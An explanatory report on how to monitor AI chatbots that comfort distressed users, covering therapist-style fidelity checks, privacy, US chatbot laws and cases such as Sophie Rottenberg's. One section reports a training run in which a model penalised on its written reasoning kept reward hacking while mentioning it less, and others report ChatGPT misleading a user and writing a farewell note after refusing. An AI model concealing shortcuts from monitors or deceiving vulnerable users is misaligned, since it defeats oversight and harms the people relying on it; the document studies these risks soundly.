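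In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out a counsellor's private thoughts about the client, which a larger model then used to write its reply. With GPT-4o writing the replies to simulated clients, training the small model to copy example thoughts raised the number of reflections per question from 0.28 to 1.11. Adding rewards for the thoughts raised it only to 1.17.

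### Penalising a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. If the reasoning in the biopsy conversation included "she wants a promise, so I'll give her one", Google's experience suggests that it would be a mistake for a developer to penalise that sentence during training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The behaviour of interest was reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts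 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% refers to the rise in total shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where training did not use the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused it to mention them less often.

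Comforting a frightened person is a very different task, and nobody has shown that the same thing would happen. Still, the support company can easily avoid the risk by penalising the promise and not the reasoning. Penalising replies carries a similar risk, because the chatbot might learn to write "I have a good feeling about this" instead, which the judge model may pass. The company should therefore keep at least one judge model, and all of its clinicians' ratings, out of training.

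### Privacy and consent to review

In the trials behind many fidelity studies, clients agree to be recorded and know roughly who will listen and why. A chatbot user may have agreed to review only by accepting general terms, and may be writing because they expect nobody else to know. In RAND's survey, most of the young people who had sought a chatbot's advice had told no one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them*, researchers who suggested filters for harmful conversations acknowledged that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

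Companies can reduce the intrusion by removing names and having software read the conversations. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers ran automated raters on the model's responses to 50,000 random user prompts, after anonymising the prompts and redacting personal details. They warn that many of the positives were probably false, and checking them usually requires a person to read the text. Single prompts also can't show drift, and if a conversation can't be traced back to its user, the company has no way to correct what the chatbot told her.

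Asking users for permission is fairer, but it distorts the sample. People who are ashamed of what they have written, or who rely heavily on the chatbot, might well be the ones who refuse. Suppose 40% of users agree to human review and 0.5% of their conversations contain a breach, while the rate among everyone else is 1.33%. The reviewers will see a rate of 0.5%, half the true overall rate of 1%.

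The company could ask separately for permission to have clinicians read stored conversations and for permission to ask follow-up questions. If a user refused both, the company could still check each reply automatically, provided it told her and didn't keep the text for other purposes. She should also know before she starts whether an alert could bring a person into the conversation. Some people would write less freely if they knew it could, and some would move to an unmonitored chatbot.

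## Checks that depend on a human therapist

Some checks on therapists work only because a therapist remembers her supervisor's feedback and can lose her licence. A chatbot learns nothing lasting from a conversation and has no career to protect, though the company behind it can sometimes provide a substitute for these checks.

### What a therapist takes from supervision

Reflective supervision depends on the therapist remembering what she and her supervisor discussed, seeing the pattern across clients and acting differently when nobody is there to prompt her. Suppose a supervisor hears the recording in which the therapist put off the stairs, and asks why she brought up the man's brother. She admits that she dreads watching anyone panic, and remembers changing the subject with another client in the spring. The next week she notices the same urge and sends him up the stairs anyway.

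A chatbot can write an admission of error very well. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes how ChatGPT gave a woman named Small a date, time and place for meeting her soulmate. When she visited the place beforehand and couldn't find the bench ChatGPT had described, it replied that it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile up the road. It later wrote, "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice." A supervisor might be pleased to hear that from a trainee. But ChatGPT had already explained away one error and then misled her again, so a good explanation didn't predict what it would write next.

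One anecdote can't show how accurate models' accounts of themselves usually are, and therapists' accounts are unreliable too. But a supervisor can compare a therapist's explanation with her next few sessions, whereas the chatbot's confession doesn't change the model that the next frightened person talks to.

The best reply is that developers can retrain or re-instruct every copy at once, which no supervisor can do with therapists. On this view, the development team does the learning, by reading the bad conversation, looking for others like it and changing the model. That seems right, and since trials have found only a small and uncertain effect of supervision on clients' symptoms, we shouldn't assume that supervising therapists works better.

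But a correction that reaches every copy of the chatbot also spreads its side effects to every copy. At the company with 100,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of which contain a false promise, a new instruction might prevent 800 of the promises but make the chatbot cold in 2% of the other 99,000 conversations, or 1,980 of them. Equally clumsy advice from a supervisor would affect only one therapist's clients. Unlike a supervisor, though, the company can test the instruction on 1,000 conversations first. About 20 of them should be cold, enough for clinicians to notice if they check for coldness as well as false promises.

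### Who answers for a mistake

A licensing board can suspend a therapist or revoke her license. A developer can withdraw a model, but that is closer to a product recall than to discipline. Some American states have responded by reserving therapy for licensed people, and others by placing duties on the companies that run chatbots.

Illinois took the first approach in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but remain fully responsible for its output. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. If they use AI on a recorded session, the client must agree in writing to that specific use, and accepting general terms doesn't count. The state's licensing department,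 IDFPR (2025), justified the law partly by citing a news report about a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict.

The act keeps therapy under the control of licensed professionals, who can lose their licences, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor chatbot conversations. Its effect on general assistants is also unclear. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health, which could cover much ordinary comforting, but it exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The woman waiting for her biopsy result could probably have had the same conversation in Illinois.

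California took the second approach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its ability to give human-like replies, meet social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. CalMatters (2025) reported that this definition would include ChatGPT. A company must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

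A second California law, known as Adam's Law, followed on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it protects users under 18, and its main duties begin in July 2027. Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, or claiming a special understanding of the child. Researchers have measured several of these failures in simulated conversations. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must extend most of the protections to all users.

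| Law | Monitoring it requires | What a violation can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | None of chatbot conversations | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| California, SB 243 | A suicide protocol with crisis referrals; a yearly count of referrals, reported from July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, if an injured person sues |
| California, SB 1119 (children) | A risk assessment before release; outside audits from 2029, every two years | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent and $15,000 if intentional; harmed children can also sue |

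The yearly count will reveal little about how well a company detects danger. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals, but one had 11,000 users who expressed suicidal thoughts and the other had 50,000. The first missed about a tenth of them and the second missed four-fifths, yet the required figures would not distinguish the companies. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the 2025 bill replaced third-party audits with this self-reporting.

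SB 1119 brings back audits for children, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The statute contains two versions of the audit rules, and another bill determines which applies. In one version, the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, which puts at least one person at personal legal risk. The company officer who vouches for the summary sent to the Attorney General does not face that penalty in either version.

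SB 1119 also deletes the earlier law's duties toward known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Most California laws take effect the January after they are signed, so children could have neither the old protections nor the new ones for the first half of 2027.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states that restrict AI therapy, including Colorado and Maine, mostly through their power to license professionals. In April, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, reviewed a bill that would require a human moderator to review what a user wrote before a chatbot could resume a conversation it had paused because of a crisis. Neither California law goes that far.

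Company liability is a serious answer to the problem of accountability, since a company can pay damages that would ruin a therapist and can change the product for everyone. But it works best for harms that can be proved in court. The monitoring provisions in these laws mostly concern suicide and children, and none specifically covers a chatbot telling an adult that her biopsy result will be fine. If she put off her appointment because of that promise, she would need some other legal ground to sue, and she might never connect the delay with the chatbot.

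### Time, scale and purpose

A therapist has days between sessions to discuss a mistake with her supervisor, but a chatbot's user may write again within a minute. That is usually too fast for a person to check replies, though software can.

Constant access is also much of the reason people use chatbots, and removing it could leave some of them without support at night. For children, SB 1119's default settings limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day, and turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Nobody appears to have tested whether such limits make emotional conversations safer, and a child could reach the limit at a bad moment.

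The number of users limits what human review can do. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people, if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. If a trained person spent five minutes on each user, the reviews would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff. That is a very large team, but perhaps feasible for a company of this size. The estimate leaves out false alarms, follow-up calls and people whose distress was less explicit.

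The agreed purpose of therapy is harder to replace. The man and his therapist have agreed to test whether he collapses when his heart races, so after ten sessions they can check whether he now takes the stairs. A user of a general assistant may ask for a recipe, help with a cover letter and comfort about a test result, all in one evening. Outcome monitoring needs a starting score and an expected course of recovery, and this user has neither. A company could ask her what she wants when the conversation turns to her distress, but she may only want to have someone to talk to until morning.

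### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. According to NPR, most of it was practical, including recipes and job applications. But she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and told it she was having suicidal thoughts. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know.

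ChatGPT's answer contained much of what would be on a safety checklist. It praised her for telling it, recommended professional help and a safety plan, and gave the number of the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she called. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points. Late in the record, the safeguards also plainly failed when ChatGPT wrote a farewell note that it had twice refused to write.

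NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts. She would have talked about the thoughts first, asking when they had begun that day and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. In her view, ChatGPT responded to the request but missed the shame behind it. A rater whose only criterion was whether the chatbot mentioned a crisis line would have passed the reply.

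A better form could ask whether the chatbot found out who else knew and helped the user work out how to tell others. Whiteside thinks both were missing. These therapist skills could carry over to a chatbot, at least in simulated tests. But a chatbot alone can't take the steps a therapist might take next, such as assessing the danger in person, calling a relative where the law allows it, or arranging emergency care. In this case, the user told ChatGPT but not the therapist, who could have acted.

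Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached other people, and that her daughter might be alive. That is possible, but Reiley also describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of struggling, and she might have told nobody. We can't tell from a single death which would have happened, and suicide rarely has one cause. The case also doesn't show that human monitoring works, because her daughter was seeing a therapist who didn't know how distressed she was.

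OpenAI has since tried to give ChatGPT some of the reach it lacked. In May 2026 it added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that works in four steps:

1. The user names somebody, who has to accept.
2. If a conversation suggests a risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person, and suggests ways to start talking to them.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation.
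4. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message without any of the conversation.

This answers part of the objection that a chatbot can't act, since people act for it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, calls it a small step in the right direction. She points out that a user can open another account, and that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. OpenAI gave NPR no figures on how many people use the feature. The feature also depends on the user naming somebody in advance, and a person who is hiding her distress from everyone may be the least likely to do so.

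### Whether a general assistant has a treatment to follow

The strongest objection to borrowing fidelity checks is that a general assistant has no treatment to be faithful to. If its developer trained it to score well on a scale for cognitive therapy, it would learn to set agendas, assign homework and question people's beliefs, none of which the woman with the biopsy asked for. This training would push the chatbot into the therapist's role, which Cheng and colleagues count as a breach in their tests. A company that advertised its scores might also find it harder to argue in Illinois that it wasn't offering therapy.

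*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, a preprint from April 2026, shows how much a therapist's standards can differ from a general assistant's. Its researchers gave four models 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy and 146 exercises in cognitive restructuring. They also made 29 harder exercises by adding statements of distress, such as mentions of self-harm thoughts. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 1.

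| | Exposure, crisis-adjacent (175 cases) | Exposure, imminent risk (6 cases) | Restructuring, ordinary (146) | Restructuring, distress added (29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The exposure columns show therapeutic appropriateness, and the other columns show an overall score. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the client's distress, so a test of warmth would not have shown the differences.

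In one exposure scenario, a client relives a car crash and describes sitting frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference reply asks for a distress rating, which keeps the client focused on the memory. Qwen wrote that the client was "currently safe in this room with me" and suggested slow breathing. A therapist who drifted might do the same with the man on the stairs. Three of the models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34 to 42% of their replies. In 49 cases Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency, for example by telling a client recalling a hostage crisis to follow police instructions.

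The paper attributes these failures to safety training, which rewards models for calming people and directing them to help. This explanation is plausible, but the study included no models without that training, so it didn't test the cause. No clinician rated the replies. The judge models agreed poorly on therapeutic appropriateness (kappa 0.27) and no better than chance on false reassurance. The chance-level result might partly reflect the fact that kappa can be low when nearly all ratings are the same, but the study still doesn't establish which model gives the least false reassurance.

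The results also have problems. Sonnet's appropriateness score for imminent risk is 0.72 in one of the paper's tables and 0.33 in another, and it is based on only six cases. The models also ranked differently in the two therapies, although the paper describes the rankings as the same. Sonnet did best in exposure, where Qwen and Gemini did badly, but Qwen and Gemini did best in the harder restructuring exercises. The much-quoted opening figure, that only 16% of chatbots built on language models have had rigorous efficacy testing, also needs care. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) traced it to a review that counted published studies rather than products in use.

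The restructuring test is the most useful for the missing-treatment objection. Under its instructions, the models had to stay in the therapist's role, not reveal that they were AI, and leave out crisis resources unless danger was imminent. When a client mentioned thoughts of self-harm, Sonnet often acknowledged them and added a safety check, and it lost marks for interfering with the exercise. Qwen and Gemini did the exercise without any such addition, and the paper calls them robust.

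Whiteside would have put the suicidal thoughts before anything else. If a member of the public wrote the same words to a companion chatbot in California, SB 243 would entitle them to a crisis referral. So the two models with the best scores behaved in a way that could be illegal in a consumer app, unless the app sent the referral separately. Hiding that they were AI could also be illegal if it would mislead a reasonable person. The same replies might be fine in a supervised treatment where a clinician had already assessed the client's risk.

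Someone who has just crashed and is sitting in the road could type almost exactly what the client in the car crash scenario said. That person needs to be told to get clear of the traffic and call for help, the kind of advice that lost Gemini marks. Training every copy of a general assistant to withhold such advice for the sake of fidelity to exposure therapy would be a dangerous mistake.

The objection therefore rules out using a therapy scale unchanged, but it is weaker against checking a general assistant at all, because the assistant still has a role even though it delivers no treatment. A chatbot can follow a rule against predicting an unseen biopsy result without acting as a therapist, and a friend or a librarian should follow it too. The scale items that carry over best to a general assistant are mostly prohibitions like this one. Prescribed techniques, such as guided discovery and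 homework, belong in products that deliver a defined treatment to people who have agreed to it.

Rottenberg's case is hard to fit into this division because she gave a general assistant the therapist's role herself. ChatGPT accepted, introducing itself as "Harry, your personal therapist", and Reiley reasonably judged it by what a therapist would have done. A company could have its chatbot decline the title and keep offering ordinary support, or hold any chatbot that accepts the title to a therapist's standard. Declining seems safer while the chatbot can't assess risk or contact anyone, and the Illinois law also favors it. But a user who has confided in nobody else may stop writing if the chatbot refuses, so the refusal would need testing as carefully as any other reply.
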